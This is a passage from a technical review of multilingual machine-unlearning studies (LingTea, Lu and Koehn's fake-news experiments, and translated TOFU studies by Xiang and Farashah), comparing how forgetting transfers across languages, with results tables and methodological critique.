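| Before unlearning | 35.8 | 35.1 | 27.2 | 36.6 | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 25.5 | 24.1 | 15.0 | 35.6 | 34.5 | 25.2 |
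| Task vectors | 28.7 | 27.9 | 20.0 | 36.6 | 35.6 | 26.5 |
| LingTea | 17.8 | 21.0 | 17.0 | 35.5 | 34.9 | 24.9 |
| LingTea, one language at a time | 13.8 | 13.4 | 9.2 | 35.7 | 35.5 | 26.9 |

In all four models, LingTea caused more forgetting than both competitors in English and the high-resource languages. In the low-resource languages, gradient ascent with retain training caused more forgetting in both of the larger models, even though LingTea's weighting is meant to help with languages a model handles poorly. LingTea did less damage in the low-resource languages, as measured by perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the language modeling loss, and it is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability. For XGLM-2.9B, perplexity on low-resource test sentences rose from 99 to 173 with LingTea and to 6,934 with gradient ascent and retain training.

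A lower forget score isn't always better, either. A model that had never seen the forget sentences should predict them about as well as the test sentences, at roughly 36% in English, but BLOOM-3B scored 17.8% after LingTea. XGLM-2.9B's average perplexity on the English forget sentences rose above 10 million, while guessing at random from its vocabulary of 250,000 tokens would give 250,000. One extreme run can greatly raise an average over three seeds, but the model was clearly giving these sentences a lower probability than it would give new ones. Anyone able to see its probabilities could probably work out which sentences the developer had removed.

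### How much the shortcut costs

The last row of the table gives reference results for applying LingTea to one language at a time. Choi and colleagues call this "Oracle", but it is not the retain-only model that often goes by that name. It shows how well the method performs without random sampling, though the computation required grows with the number of languages.

These are the forget-set scores for all four models, again as memorization accuracy in percent:

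| Model | Languages | Before | LingTea | One language at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM-564M | English | 34.6 | 19.3 | 17.2 |
| | High-resource | 34.8 | 22.2 | 18.7 |
| | Low-resource | 30.8 | 19.5 | 16.6 |
| XGLM-2.9B | English | 36.8 | 19.9 | 19.7 |
| | High-resource | 37.8 | 23.5 | 22.4 |
| | Low-resource | 36.5 | 23.1 | 18.9 |
| BLOOM-560M | English | 28.4 | 18.2 | 13.9 |
| | High-resource | 27.9 | 20.2 | 13.3 |
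| | Low-resource | 19.9 | 13.8 | 9.9 |
| BLOOM-3B | English | 35.8 | 17.8 | 13.8 |
| | High-resource | 35.1 | 21.0 | 13.4 |
| | Low-resource | 27.2 | 17.0 | 9.2 |

The gap is fairly small for XGLM, where Choi and colleagues call the results comparable, but large for BLOOM. In BLOOM-560M's high-resource languages, unlearning one language at a time lowered the score to 13.3, almost twice the drop achieved by LingTea, which lowered it to 20.2. Unlearning one language at a time also gave higher accuracy on the test sentences in all twelve comparisons, so it didn't achieve more forgetting by sacrificing what the model should have kept.

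Part of the gap may come from differences in the amount of training. If the runs were equally long, the reference gave each language about ten times as many updates. Early stopping makes that hard to judge, since a run could end whenever it stopped improving. It is also unclear whether the reference is one model that went through ten rounds of unlearning or ten separate models, each tested in its own language. With ten separate models, the scores would not reflect any damage that unlearning in Swahili does to French, and a developer couldn't deploy the result as a single model.

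### Results on facts

The second dataset, BMLAMA-53, contains about 3,000 facts in each of 53 languages, according to *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (2023). The model has to complete statements such as "Paris is the capital of" with the right answer. Choi and colleagues chose 32 facts to forget and nine languages: English, five high-resource languages (French, Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic and Vietnamese) and three with a moderate amount of training text (Catalan, Hindi and Bengali). As before, the unlearning and query languages were the same, and the learning languages are unknown.

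The score is the percentage of facts for which the model ranks the right answer first. These are the results for the forget facts in English:

| Model | Before | Gradient ascent with retain training | LingTea | One language at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM-564M | 28.1 | 27.1 | 25.0 | 5.2 |
| XGLM-2.9B | 34.4 | 29.2 | 14.6 | 13.5 |
| BLOOM-560M | 31.3 | 15.6 | 9.4 | 7.3 |
| BLOOM-3B | 50.0 | 16.7 | 19.8 | 17.7 |

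With only 32 facts, each fact accounts for about three points, so small differences mean little. XGLM-564M got nine of the English facts right before unlearning and eight after, even though LingTea's forget examples included English ones. The one-language run shows that the model could have forgotten most of them. Choi and colleagues suggest that sampling some languages more often might help, but they didn't test it.

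Unlearning made BLOOM-3B forget well over half of the facts it could recall in English. In the high-resource languages, its average score fell from 24.4 to 6.3. Its score on the 1,024 test facts should have stayed the same but rose from 26.8 to 32.0 in those languages. The blended target probably explains the rise, since the retain loss trains the model on facts in the same format. Good retention scores on similar material are therefore harder to interpret, because the extra training can hide some of the damage and a user's questions may not resemble the retain set.

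The facts are also an odd choice for unlearning. Choi and colleagues accept that a model that no longer knows which country has Paris as its capital may make up an answer, and that editing might suit real facts better. They defend the choice by saying the task resembles removing the names of copyrighted characters.

### Does the confidence weight help?

The two extremes of the formula are methods in their own right. With $\kappa=0$, LingTea becomes gradient ascent with ordinary retain training. With $\kappa=1$, it becomes gradient ascent with only the distance from the teacher. On the FLORES sentences, BLOOM-3B gave these results for English and for the low-resource languages:

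| Retain loss | Forget accuracy: English | Forget accuracy: low-resource | Test perplexity: English | Test perplexity: low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 35.8 | 27.2 | 43 | 155 |
| Language modeling only ($\kappa=0$) | 25.5 | 15.0 | 55 | 312 |
| Distance from teacher only ($\kappa=1$) | 21.3 | 17.5 | 335 | 785 |
| LingTea | 17.8 | 17.0 | 51 | 233 |

Mixing the two losses clearly beats using only the distance from the teacher. The difference is extreme for XGLM-2.9B, whose English test perplexity was 26,178 with distance alone and 102 with LingTea. Distance alone kept slightly more memorization accuracy, at 37.2% compared with 35.2%. The two measures can disagree because accuracy depends only on the model's top guess, while perplexity also depends on how little probability the model gave to the right tokens it missed.

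To test whether the weight needs to adapt to each text, Choi and colleagues ran BLOOM-3B with $\kappa$ fixed at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The adaptive version had the lowest forget score in English and in both groups of other languages, and its test scores were competitive.

That result is a little surprising, because the adaptive weight probably didn't vary much between languages. If a model's probabilities are well calibrated, the average probability it gives to the correct token can't exceed the accuracy of its top guess. BLOOM-3B's accuracy on the test sentences was 36.6% in English and 22.8% in Swahili, so on similar retain sentences $\kappa$ would average at most about 0.37 and 0.23. A fixed value of 0.3 is between these two limits, so most of the benefit should come from mixing the losses in roughly the right proportion. Adapting the weight to each text may also help, but three seeds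 and a few dozen forget sentences are weak evidence for that.

### General abilities and larger forget sets

Choi and colleagues also checked whether unlearning harmed abilities unrelated to the forget set. They ran the two larger models, before and after LingTea, on five multilingual tests without worked examples. The tests covered inference (XNLI), working out what a pronoun refers to (XWinograd), cause and effect (XCOPA), choosing the ending of a story (XStoryCloze) and recognizing paraphrases (PAWS-X).

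Scores before and after unlearning differed by at most 0.9 points for XGLM-2.9B and 2.0 points for BLOOM-3B. This is encouraging, but the five tests had limited power to detect damage. Four of them offer two options, so guessing scores about 50%. Both original models scored close to that on PAWS-X and below 60% on XCOPA and XStoryCloze, so they had little ability to lose on those tests. Only XWinograd, at about 71%, left much room for a drop. None of the tests requires the model to write text, so they wouldn't reveal a loss of fluency in Basque or Telugu.

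When Choi and colleagues increased the number of forget sentences for BLOOM-3B from 32 to 128, unlearning became harder and memorization accuracy stopped improving. The model forgot the larger set less thoroughly, but its performance on the test sentences stayed stable.

Jang and colleagues had found that making English models forget many texts at once did substantial harm to the models, and that forgetting the texts in smaller groups, one after another, did less. Choi and colleagues tried the same approach in ten languages and saw no significant improvement. This matters because deletion requests would arrive over months or years, so a developer would have to unlearn in stages anyway.

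They explain this by saying that the languages multiply the work, because 128 sentences in ten languages make 1,280 texts, forty times as many as 32 sentences in one language. That may explain why unlearning is harder in ten languages than in one. But the experiment began with 32 sentences in ten languages, or 320 texts, so the number of texts grew only fourfold. Even the largest set, 128 sentences, is small compared with a book such as *The Little Prince*.

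## Fake news taught in one language: unlearning in English, in the original language, or both

Nobody knows in which languages BLOOM and XGLM learned the LingTea sentences. In *Every Language Counts* (2024), Lu and Koehn avoided this problem by teaching a model false news stories in one language at a time. They concluded that unlearning in both English and the original language removes the false claims in all languages, but unlearning in only one of the two does not. The paper first appeared in June 2024, the same month as LingTea. The final version, *Learn and Unlearn* (2025), was published at the language technology conference EMNLP and reaches the same conclusion.

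### Teaching a model false claims

Lu and Koehn collected 100 English news articles and made a second version of each with false information added. One article described an exhibition of AI art at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. In the false version, some of the works contained subliminal messages designed to influence visitors.

GPT-4 then rewrote each true article 100 times and each false one 20 times, which produced 10,000 true texts and 2,000 false ones. Lu and Koehn used NLLB-200 to translate the false texts into four languages they class as high-resource (German, French, Simplified Chinese and Russian) and four as low-resource (Javanese, Urdu, Hausa and Armenian).

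Including English, there were nine learning languages, with one model for each, all starting from Llama 3 8B. Each model trained on the true texts in English and the false texts in one language, then on 1,000 English questions and answers about the true articles. The true material stayed in English to imitate a developer whose filters catch false stories in English but miss them in other languages. A tenth model, the retain-only model, never saw the false texts.

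GPT-4 translated the test's 100 questions about the false claims into the other eight languages. It also judged whether each answer contained the false claim, so each model has a count of false answers out of 100 for each query language. The retain-only model gave almost no false answers, so the target after unlearning is zero, and the share of false answers after unlearning is roughly the residual access.

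### How far the claims spread

All nine models gave at least 60 false answers when asked in the language they had learned the fake news in, and at least 20 when asked in English. The count often passed 40 when the learning and query languages were both high-resource, and was typically above 20 when either was low-resource. Claims taught in English spread the most.

Lu and Koehn report that the model taught in Hausa gave 82 false answers in Hausa and at most 11 in any other language, which conflicts with the minimum of 20 they give for English questions. If the figure of 11 is right, false claims taught in a low-resource language can spread to other languages much less than the general figures suggest.

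The counts are high compared with the scores reported by Xiang and colleagues, whose Qwen model learned about the TOFU authors in one language and scored at most 16 out of 100 in any other. The two measures aren't directly comparable, and part of the difference may come from the language of the answers. When Lu and Koehn asked in a high-resource language about claims taught in a third language, 62% of the false answers contained English, 46% the query language and 30% the learning language (an answer could mix languages). So a French question about a claim taught in Russian often got a false answer in English, which still counted as spread to French.

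The design may also have helped the false claims spread across languages. Each false article repeated a true story that the model had been trained on in 100 English versions, so the model had already learned a lot that was relevant to an English question about the exhibition. If a false claim appeared only in a Hausa text, with no English coverage of the same event, it might affect answers in other languages less often.

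### Three ways to unlearn

Lu and Koehn used gradient difference for unlearning. The forget set was new rewrites of the false articles, and the retain set was new rewrites of the matching true ones. Only the language of the forget set changed between conditions. They stopped a run if the model's score on questions about the true news fell by more than 20%, though an appendix gives a different rule, which is to stop when perplexity reaches 150.

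When the model had learned the claims in English, unlearning in English removed 94% of the false answers across the query languages. The results for the other eight models were much less even. The table shows how the number of false answers changed for these eight models. Its last two columns exclude English and the learning language.

| Forget examples in | Asked in English | Asked in the learning language | Asked in other high-resource languages | Asked in other low-resource languages |
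|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −90% | −55% | −63% | smaller falls, some rises |
| The learning language | +11% | −97% | little change | −84% |
| Half English, half the learning language | nearly all removed | nearly all removed | nearly all removed | nearly all removed |

With English forget examples, false answers in the language the fake news was taught in fell by 55% early in the run, and further training didn't reduce them any more. A developer who tested only in English would see a 90% reduction and could easily release a model that still gave Russian speakers almost half of the false answers.

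Unlearning in the language the fake news was taught in had nearly the opposite result. It worked in that language and in the low-resource languages, but it had little effect in the high-resource languages and none in English.

Lu and Koehn explain the pattern by the language in which the models answered before unlearning. When asked in a high-resource language, the models mostly answered in English or in the language of the question. Their answers to questions about the false claims in low-resource languages often included the language in which the claims were taught. Lu and Koehn infer that the high-resource answers use knowledge that has already spread between languages, which English forget examples can reach, and that the low-resource answers use knowledge still tied to the original text.

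Farashah and colleagues consider resource level an insufficient explanation because the unlearning method and the similarity between languages may also matter. An experiment by Lu and Koehn supports the point about similarity. They taught a model fake news in one language, used forget examples in a related language, and then asked questions in the first language. Dutch forget examples removed 27 false answers from the model taught in German, but Hindi examples removed only 3 from the model taught in Urdu. Hindi and Urdu are very similar when spoken but use different scripts, and in Skow and colleagues' Hindi experiment, a change of script was enough to block most of the forgetting.

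Unlearning with a mix of English and the language the fake news was taught in worked much better than unlearning in either language alone. Lu and Koehn kept a random half of the examples in English and translated the rest, so the mixed forget set was no larger, and the improvement came from the choice of languages rather than extra data.

### Can unlearning strengthen a claim elsewhere?

*Every Language Counts* warns in its abstract that standard unlearning, which usually relies on English data, could reinforce harmful content in other languages. The evidence for this is limited where the forget examples were only in English. False answers rose in some low-resource cases, mainly for questions in Armenian.

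False answers increased most clearly when unlearning used neither English nor the learning language. Lu and Koehn translated the forget set into 20 other languages, from Spanish and Japanese to Kamba and Dyula, and picked a language at random for each example. Although they doubled the amount of data, each language got only about a tenth as many examples as in a single-language run. False answers fell in the three unlearning languages they checked, but rose by 30% in English, 25% in the high-resource languages and 117% in the low-resource ones.

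These are relative changes, so their importance depends on the starting count. If a model answered 30 of 100 English questions falsely, the 11% rise in the table would mean about three more false answers, which could be noise. A 117% rise from 20 would mean about 23 more, which is harder to dismiss as noise.

Lu and Koehn's explanation is that unlearning finds a shortcut that blocks the claim in one language and pushes it into the parts of the model that serve other languages. They didn't examine the models' internals to test this. A simpler possibility is that unlearning changed the language of the answers. A model trained away from Hindi and Bengali text might switch to English more often, and a model can often state a fact in one language that it fails to state in another. Counting how many answers were in each language after unlearning would help settle this, but Lu and Koehn did so only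 before unlearning.

Xiang and colleagues saw no such rise. They taught each of four models in Chinese, German, Russian or Turkish, then unlearned in the same language. The English score fell by 2 to 6 points every time, but it had started at only 8 to 16, and their main method was DPO instead of gradient difference.

### Testing the rule

Lu and Koehn effectively conclude that unlearning a false claim in both English and its original language will remove it in every language. But each of their models learned its false claims in a single language, so there was only one original language to cover. They acknowledge that fake news often circulates in several languages, but argue that a developer can split it into language-specific parts.

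In the Qwen results described earlier, omitting one of three learning languages from unlearning left most of the knowledge in that language intact. The developer should therefore unlearn the claim in English and in *every* language in which the model learned it. For a story that circulated in Russian, Urdu and French, that means four languages.

English may not always be necessary either. In the four models that Xiang and colleagues taught in a language other than English, unlearning in the learning language alone left scores of 11 or lower in all five query languages. Very little of the fake news had spread to English, so there was little for English forget examples to remove.

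Llama 3's training data was mostly English, and the true stories and practice questions that Lu and Koehn then gave it were all in English. This would make English the model's default language for answering a question asked in another language. In a model trained mainly on Chinese, the useful language to combine with the original one for unlearning might be Chinese. Lu and Koehn tested only one 8-billion-parameter model, so their results can't show whether English matters in itself or because it is the model's dominant language.

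"All languages" here also means nine query languages. That is a small sample, given that Skow and colleagues later tested 173 other language and script combinations and found that forgetting spread to them unevenly.

#### The judge

Lu and Koehn used GPT-4 to judge which answers were false. As a check, human evaluators with translation tools reviewed ten random answers for each pair of learning and query languages, without seeing GPT-4's judgments. Lu and Koehn found no statistical difference between the human and GPT-4 judgments in any language. Ten answers per pair is enough to detect severe errors in GPT-4's judgments but not a moderate bias.

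The human check also covered only answers from before unlearning. Answers after unlearning may be vague, half in another language or nonsensical, which makes them harder to judge. GPT-4 would probably mark gibberish as free of the false claim, which counts as successful unlearning.

Even a correct "no" shows only that the model didn't state the claim when asked an ordinary question. Xiang and colleagues adjusted Qwen's internal activations and recovered more than half of its lost English score, so their unlearning had suppressed the facts rather than erased them. The same may be true of these false claims.

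#### General ability

Fewer false answers can also result from general damage to the model. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) reports that gradient ascent with English or Japanese forget examples cut access to the target facts to nearly zero in every language tested, but access to knowledge the model should have kept was similarly low.

Lu and Koehn checked for this with translated versions of GSM, a set of school math problems, and ARC, a set of science questions. The original Llama 3 models were hard to test this way, so they repeated the experiment on the instruction-tuned version. The table gives its accuracy before unlearning and the change in percentage points under each condition:

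| Test language | Accuracy before | Change, English only | Change, learning language only | Change, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92% | −7 | −25 | 0 |
| German | 79% | 0 | −24 | 0 |
| Russian | 78% | −10 | −26 | 0 |
| French | 77% | +1 | −26 | +1 |
| Chinese | 77% | −10 | −47 | −2 |
| Urdu | 64% | −21 | −38 | −1 |
| Hausa | 30% | −3 | −23 | 0 |

Unlearning only in the language used to teach the fake news severely damaged the model. Its accuracy in Chinese fell by more than half, and it could barely answer in Hausa. This casts doubt on the 84% reduction in low-resource languages, since some of that reduction may reflect the model getting worse at those languages.

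The mixed forget set did almost no damage, which is the best evidence for the rule. This result is also puzzling, because half of the set's examples were in the learning language, and a forget set entirely in that language was very harmful. Lu and Koehn suggest that mixing languages makes the model forget a more specific meaning and leaves its general language skills intact.

This makes some sense. Lu and Koehn describe translating only the forget set, so the retain articles apparently stayed in English. If every forget text is in Hausa and every retain text is in English, the model can satisfy both parts of the loss by getting worse at Hausa. Adding English forget examples makes that shortcut less effective, because the model must also distinguish true English articles from false ones. But the mixed runs may also have stopped earlier, before much damage was done. The table also doesn't show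 that the mixed runs in the main experiment were equally harmless, because Lu and Koehn used different models for the main false-answer counts and the ability tests.

### Finding the original language

To apply the rule, a developer has to know where the claim came from. Lu and Koehn knew because they had added it to the training data themselves. A developer with access to the training data could search for the claim, but would have to do so in every plausible language and recognize it in different wordings.

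Lu and Koehn propose using perplexity instead. The developer translates a text containing the claim into several languages and looks for the language in which the model predicts the text unusually well. They tried this with false articles and with questions and answers about the claims. The table compares the model taught in German with the standard instruction-tuned Llama 3, which had learned none of the claims.

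| Language of the text | Articles: standard model | Articles: taught in German | Questions and answers: standard model | Questions and answers: taught in German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.9 | 3.2 | 17.4 | 10.7 |
| German | 2.2 | 1.2 | 14.7 | 6.9 |
| Armenian | 3.4 | 3.7 | 16.0 | 3.9 |

These results are mixed, although Lu and Koehn consider the method effective. On the articles, German has the lowest perplexity in the model taught in German, but also in the standard model. The result is therefore informative only when the two models are compared, and a developer may not have a clean model to compare with. On the questions and answers, the method gives the wrong language. Armenian has the lowest perplexity and the largest drop from the standard model, although the fake-news model was not trained on the claims in Armenian.

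The method worked better on false answers that the models had written themselves. In German, these answers had a perplexity of 6.4 under the standard model and 2.1 under the model taught in German. In Armenian, they had a perplexity of 6.9 under the standard model and 1.3 under the model taught in Armenian. Using such answers is also more practical, because a developer can get the model to repeat the claim without having the original article.

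A developer who is still unsure of the original language could include several suspected languages in the forget set. Lu and Koehn say that larger mixtures also work if they contain English and the original language, but they give no figures for this. Leaving both out is much riskier. The 20-language forget set contained neither, and false answers more than doubled in the low-resource languages.

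## Unlearning in one language and asking in others: two translated TOFU experiments

In Lu and Koehn's fake-news models, English forget examples worked much better in some languages than in others, but their experiments didn't show why. Two studies from 2026 investigated the reason using translated versions of TOFU. Xiang and colleagues mainly taught models about TOFU's invented authors in one language at a time, while Farashah and colleagues taught a single model in ten languages at once. Both groups then applied unlearning in one language and asked the models about the authors in all of the languages.

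### Five languages in every combination

Xiang and colleagues chose their languages to separate the effect of script from that of language family. German shares both with English. Turkish uses the Latin alphabet but is unrelated to English, Russian is related but uses another alphabet, and Chinese shares neither.

They fine-tuned five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, each on all 200 authors in a different language. They then made each copy forget two authors, using forget examples in one of the five languages, and asked the 40 questions about those authors in all five languages. They repeated this with five randomly drawn pairs of authors.

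The unlearning method was DPO, with refusals as the preferred replies. A second model scored each answer by judging whether the answer and the reference answer imply each other, and its judgments matched those of human judges in 89% of the cases they checked. A refusal scores close to zero, even if the unlearned model still encodes the fact.

The results table has a block for each learning language. The top row of a block gives the fine-tuned model's scores in the five query languages, and each row below gives the change in those scores after unlearning in one language. In the Turkish block, for example, the top row has 99 for Turkish questions and the row for English unlearning has −55, so the model still scored 44 in Turkish after unlearning in English.

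The part of the table that is easiest to interpret is where the query language is also the learning language, because there the model knew the facts well to begin with:

| Learned and asked in | Score before | Unlearned in English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −7 | −17 | −13 | −16 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | −77 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
| German | 90 | −41 | −3 | −86 | −10 | −8 |
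| Russian | 95 | −10 | −6 | −11 | −90 | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −17 | −29 | −16 | −95 |

Unlearning facts in the language the model had learned them in left scores of only 3 to 5. For facts learned in German or Turkish, English was the best other language to unlearn in, but it still left about half of the score. Unlearning in English removed about a tenth of what the model had learned in Russian and nothing of what it had learned in Chinese.

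The Turkish result is surprising because the model that learned in Turkish scored only 11 on English questions about the same authors, yet unlearning with English forget examples cut its Turkish score for the forget authors by more than half. The effect was specific to those authors, since the Turkish score for the retained authors fell only from 93 to 91.

Xiang and colleagues attribute this to the gap between understanding a question and answering it in the same language. When they asked this model in English but told it to reply in Turkish, its score rose by 33 points. The model could evidently retrieve the fact from an English question, so training on English questions could also interfere with that fact. The gain was also 33 points for the model that learned in German, 20 for Russian and 11 for Chinese. The gains follow nearly the same order as the drops after English unlearning.

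Across all 20 pairs of different languages, the correlation between this gain and the transfer of forgetting was 0.50, so the gain accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in transfer. For example, the 61-point gain on German questions mentioned earlier was the largest, but unlearning in German lowered that model's English score by only 17 points.

### Script, family and pretraining coverage

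Xiang and colleagues conclude that forgetting transfers best between languages that share both a script and a family, such as English and German, and that languages with a lot of pretraining text make better pivots. To check these claims, they repeated the experiment with Qwen taught in all five languages, with Google's Gemma2-9B, and with NPO and gradient ascent in place of DPO. The table gives the points lost after English-only unlearning, out of the starting score. "One" means the model learned the facts only in the query language.

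| Asked in | Qwen, DPO, one | Qwen, DPO, all five | Gemma, DPO, one | NPO, one | Gradient ascent, one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 55 of 99 | 49 of 92 | 83 of 91 | 60 of 91 | 79 of 91 |
| German | 41 of 90 | 45 of 95 | 79 of 95 | 54 of 95 | 85 of 95 |
| Russian | 10 of 95 | 19 of 97 | 60 of 90 | 56 of 90 | 72 of 90 |
| Chinese | 0 of 82 | 8 of 100 | 42 of 91 | 54 of 91 | 79 of 91 |

The starting scores in the last two columns are identical to Gemma's, so those runs presumably used Gemma. All the Gemma results come from single runs.

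With DPO, script clearly mattered. Turkish, which uses the Latin script, lost far more than Russian in both models, even though Russian is related to English and Turkish isn't. Language family had less effect. Russian lost more than Chinese, as expected if family matters, but German, which shares both script and family with English, lost no more than Turkish.

The order of the languages did not hold for the other two methods. NPO removed between 57% and 66% of the score in every language, and gradient ascent removed between 80% and 89%. Xiang and colleagues describe the patterns as broadly consistent across methods, but with English as the pivot, script and family predicted almost nothing about the NPO and gradient ascent results. Some of the gradient ascent results may reflect general damage to the model, since Russian forget examples removed 64 of 91 points from facts learned in Turkish.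 The published retain scores can't be used to check this because they cover only DPO on Qwen.

The claim about pretraining coverage depends almost entirely on English. In the Qwen model that learned the facts in all five languages, English forget examples lowered the score in the other four by 30 points on average. German examples lowered it by 24, Turkish by about 20, Chinese by 14 and Russian by 11. Chinese examples had less effect than Turkish ones even though Xiang and colleagues count Chinese as a high-coverage language and Qwen's developer is a Chinese company. Coverage may still help, with the unusual Chinese script hiding the benefit, but five languages are too few to tell.

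#### The problem of low starting scores

Each of the first five Qwen models knew the facts well only in its learning language. Of the 125 changes in the main table, 100 start from a score of 16 or less. Scores that low can't fall far, so a small drop from one of them doesn't mean that forgetting failed to transfer. A difference of a few points between two cells is often within the margin of error.

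Even a score that falls almost to zero may not show targeted forgetting. In the model that learned in Turkish, English unlearning lowered the English score for the forget authors from 11 to 1, but it also lowered the score for the retained authors from 11 to 4. Much of the apparent forgetting was therefore a general loss of English answers, perhaps because the model now refused more English questions. The 55-point drop in Turkish is better evidence of targeted forgetting, because the retained authors were almost unaffected there.

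These limits don't undermine the main claims about English as a pivot, because the claims also hold for the model that learned the facts in all five languages, where every score started at 92 or higher. The German and Turkish scores fell by about half whether or not the model had also learned the facts in English.

#### Changes inside the model

Xiang and colleagues also compared the internal activations for the same question before and after unlearning. The activations barely changed in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, though they changed somewhat more for Chinese than for the other languages. They changed much more in the later layers, where the model turns what it has retrieved into words of a particular language. This suggests that unlearning interfered mainly with producing the answer, although similar activations don't prove that the model still retrieved the fact. Much of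 the supposedly forgotten knowledge was recoverable.

### Ten languages in one model

Farashah and colleagues used Aya-Expanse 8B, a multilingual model from Cohere. They trained it on facts about all 200 authors in English, French, Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Farsi, Korean, Hindi, Hebrew and Indonesian. They then made it forget two authors, using forget examples in only one language per run. Every language began at 0.90 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1, so this experiment avoids the low starting scores.

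They compared gradient difference, gradient difference with a KL penalty for drifting from the original model, and NPO. The score was the average probability per token of the right answer. They also trained a retain-only model, so their results can be converted into residual access, where 0 means removed. With English as the pivot, it comes to:

| Asked in | Gradient difference | With KL penalty | NPO |
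|---|---|---|---|
| English | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.18 |
| French | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Indonesian | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Korean | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| Russian | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Japanese | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| Hebrew | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| Arabic | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Farsi | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Hindi | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.97 |

The negative values mean that the model gave the right answers a lower probability than a model that had never seen them.

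Farashah and colleagues conclude that unlearning stays mostly within its own language, whatever the method. To support the claim that the method matters little, they report correlations of 0.77 to 0.92 between the three methods' results. These correlations show that unlearning in English had the most effect on much the same languages under each method. They don't measure the overall size of the effect, which differed widely. Average residual access in the nine other languages was 0.49 with gradient difference, 0.39 with the KL penalty and 0.84 with NPO.

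NPO's effect may look so contained partly because it hadn't finished unlearning. It left 18% of the access even in English. All three methods trained for five epochs (passes through the data) at the same learning rate, but NPO's updates shrink as an answer becomes less likely. It would be fairer to compare the methods at the point where each had removed the same amount of access in English.

#### Which languages made good pivots?

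With plain gradient difference, English was the best pivot of the ten. With the KL penalty, Indonesian and Russian did much better than English, leaving average residual access of 0.23 and 0.24 in the other languages. But they also did the most damage, lowering the score for retained authors in the unlearning language to 0.55 for Indonesian and 0.53 for Russian, compared with 0.76 for English. Some of the extra forgetting in other languages may therefore be indiscriminate.

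The results of the ten-language study don't fit well with Lu and Koehn's explanation that the spread of forgetting depends mainly on whether languages are high-resource or low-resource. Hindi, the worst pivot, is in the lowest of the study's three resource classes, but Arabic, the second worst with both gradient difference methods, is in the top class with English.

Farashah and colleagues also stress that transfer is often stronger in one direction than in the other. In one of their examples, an invented author has won the Prix Goncourt, a French literary prize. After unlearning in English with gradient difference, the model still named the prize when asked in French. After unlearning in French, it gave an invented award when asked in English. They take this as a sign that unlearning in a language with less training data can affect English more than unlearning in English affects that language.

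That question isn't representative. On average, English unlearning with gradient difference left a score of 0.24 in French, while French unlearning left 0.32 in English, so English had the stronger effect. The paper also overstates the difference between Farsi and Arabic. It says that unlearning in Arabic had only a marginal effect on Farsi, but with the KL penalty, unlearning in Arabic lowered the Farsi score from 0.91 to 0.41. Unlearning in Farsi did have a larger effect, lowering the Arabic score from 0.91 to 0.28.

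#### Grammar as an explanation

To find out what predicts the spread, Farashah and colleagues took three measures of the distance between languages from URIEL, a database of linguistic features. They correlated each measure with the share of the original score that remained after unlearning, across the 90 ordered pairs of different languages.

| Distance between languages | Correlation with what remained |
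|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.35 to 0.40 |
| Inventory of speech sounds | 0.22 to 0.30 |
| Phonology | 0.12 to 0.17 |

The ranges cover the three methods. A positive correlation means that more knowledge survived in more distant languages. Syntactic distance was the best predictor, but it accounts for only 12% to 16% of the variation. Each language appears in 18 of the 90 pairs, so the pairs aren't independent, and the very small p-values that Farashah and colleagues report overstate the certainty.

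The Hindi results give some support to the idea that syntax plays a role. With both versions of gradient difference, Hindi forget examples had the most effect on Japanese, Korean and Farsi. All three usually put the verb at the end of the sentence, as Hindi does, and only Farsi belongs to the same language family as Hindi. The transfer between Korean and English is harder to explain. With gradient difference, unlearning in either language removed at least three-quarters of the access in the other, even though their grammar and scripts are very different.

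Farashah and colleagues interpret their results as evidence for structural and lexical similarity. None of their three measures covers vocabulary, though, because "inventory" in URIEL refers to speech sounds. The researchers also didn't test script or shared tokens, which are more obvious candidates for a model that reads text.

#### Damage to other abilities

Unlearning in English with gradient difference lowered the score for retained authors from 0.98 to 0.74 in English and by 0.05 to 0.10 in the other languages. With NPO, the English score was still 0.96. Model utility in English fell from 0.58 to 0.52 with gradient difference and rose to 0.61 with NPO. NPO also forgot less, which may explain its better scores.

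As a broader test, Farashah and colleagues measured perplexity on 500 ordinary web sentences per language. Unlearning in English raised it the least, by an average of 0.55 across the ten languages, and unlearning in Farsi raised it the most, by 1.44. Perplexity sometimes rose most in a language other than the one used for unlearning. After unlearning in English or French, it rose most in Indonesian.

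They conclude that unlearning is more stable in high-resource languages, but their results show this only for English. The average increase was about the same in each resource class, at 0.98 for the four languages in the top class, 1.02 for the three in the middle class and 0.98 for the three in the lowest.

### Forgetting a stereotype

Farashah and colleagues ran a parallel experiment on national stereotypes, which they had begun to study in English, French and Hindi in a workshop paper, *Unlearning Geo-Cultural Stereotypes in Multilingual LLMs* (Farashah et al., 2025). They made multiple-choice questions from SeeGULL, a dataset of stereotypes about people from 178 countries, and translated the questions into the same ten languages. One question describes a wealthy person and asks where the person is from. The options are South Korean (the stereotype), Liberian, Algerian, Cocos Island and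 "Unknown".

Training penalized the stereotyped answer and rewarded "Unknown". Nobody taught the model these stereotypes for the experiment, so the languages it learned them in are unknown, and there is no retain-only model for comparison.

The stereotype results were very different from those for TOFU. Unlearning in English substantially reduced stereotyped answers in all ten languages, with both NPO and the main method. Unlearning in other languages often had a similar effect, though its size varied. This happened even though training used one pass through the data instead of five and a lower learning rate.

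Part of the reason may be that a model can learn stereotypes from text in many languages and store them in a form the languages share. The two tasks also trained the model to do different things. It had to stop giving 40 specific answers to forget two authors, while still answering the same kinds of questions about 198 others. For the SeeGULL test, it could learn the simple rule of choosing "Unknown", and nothing in that training set required it to name a nationality.

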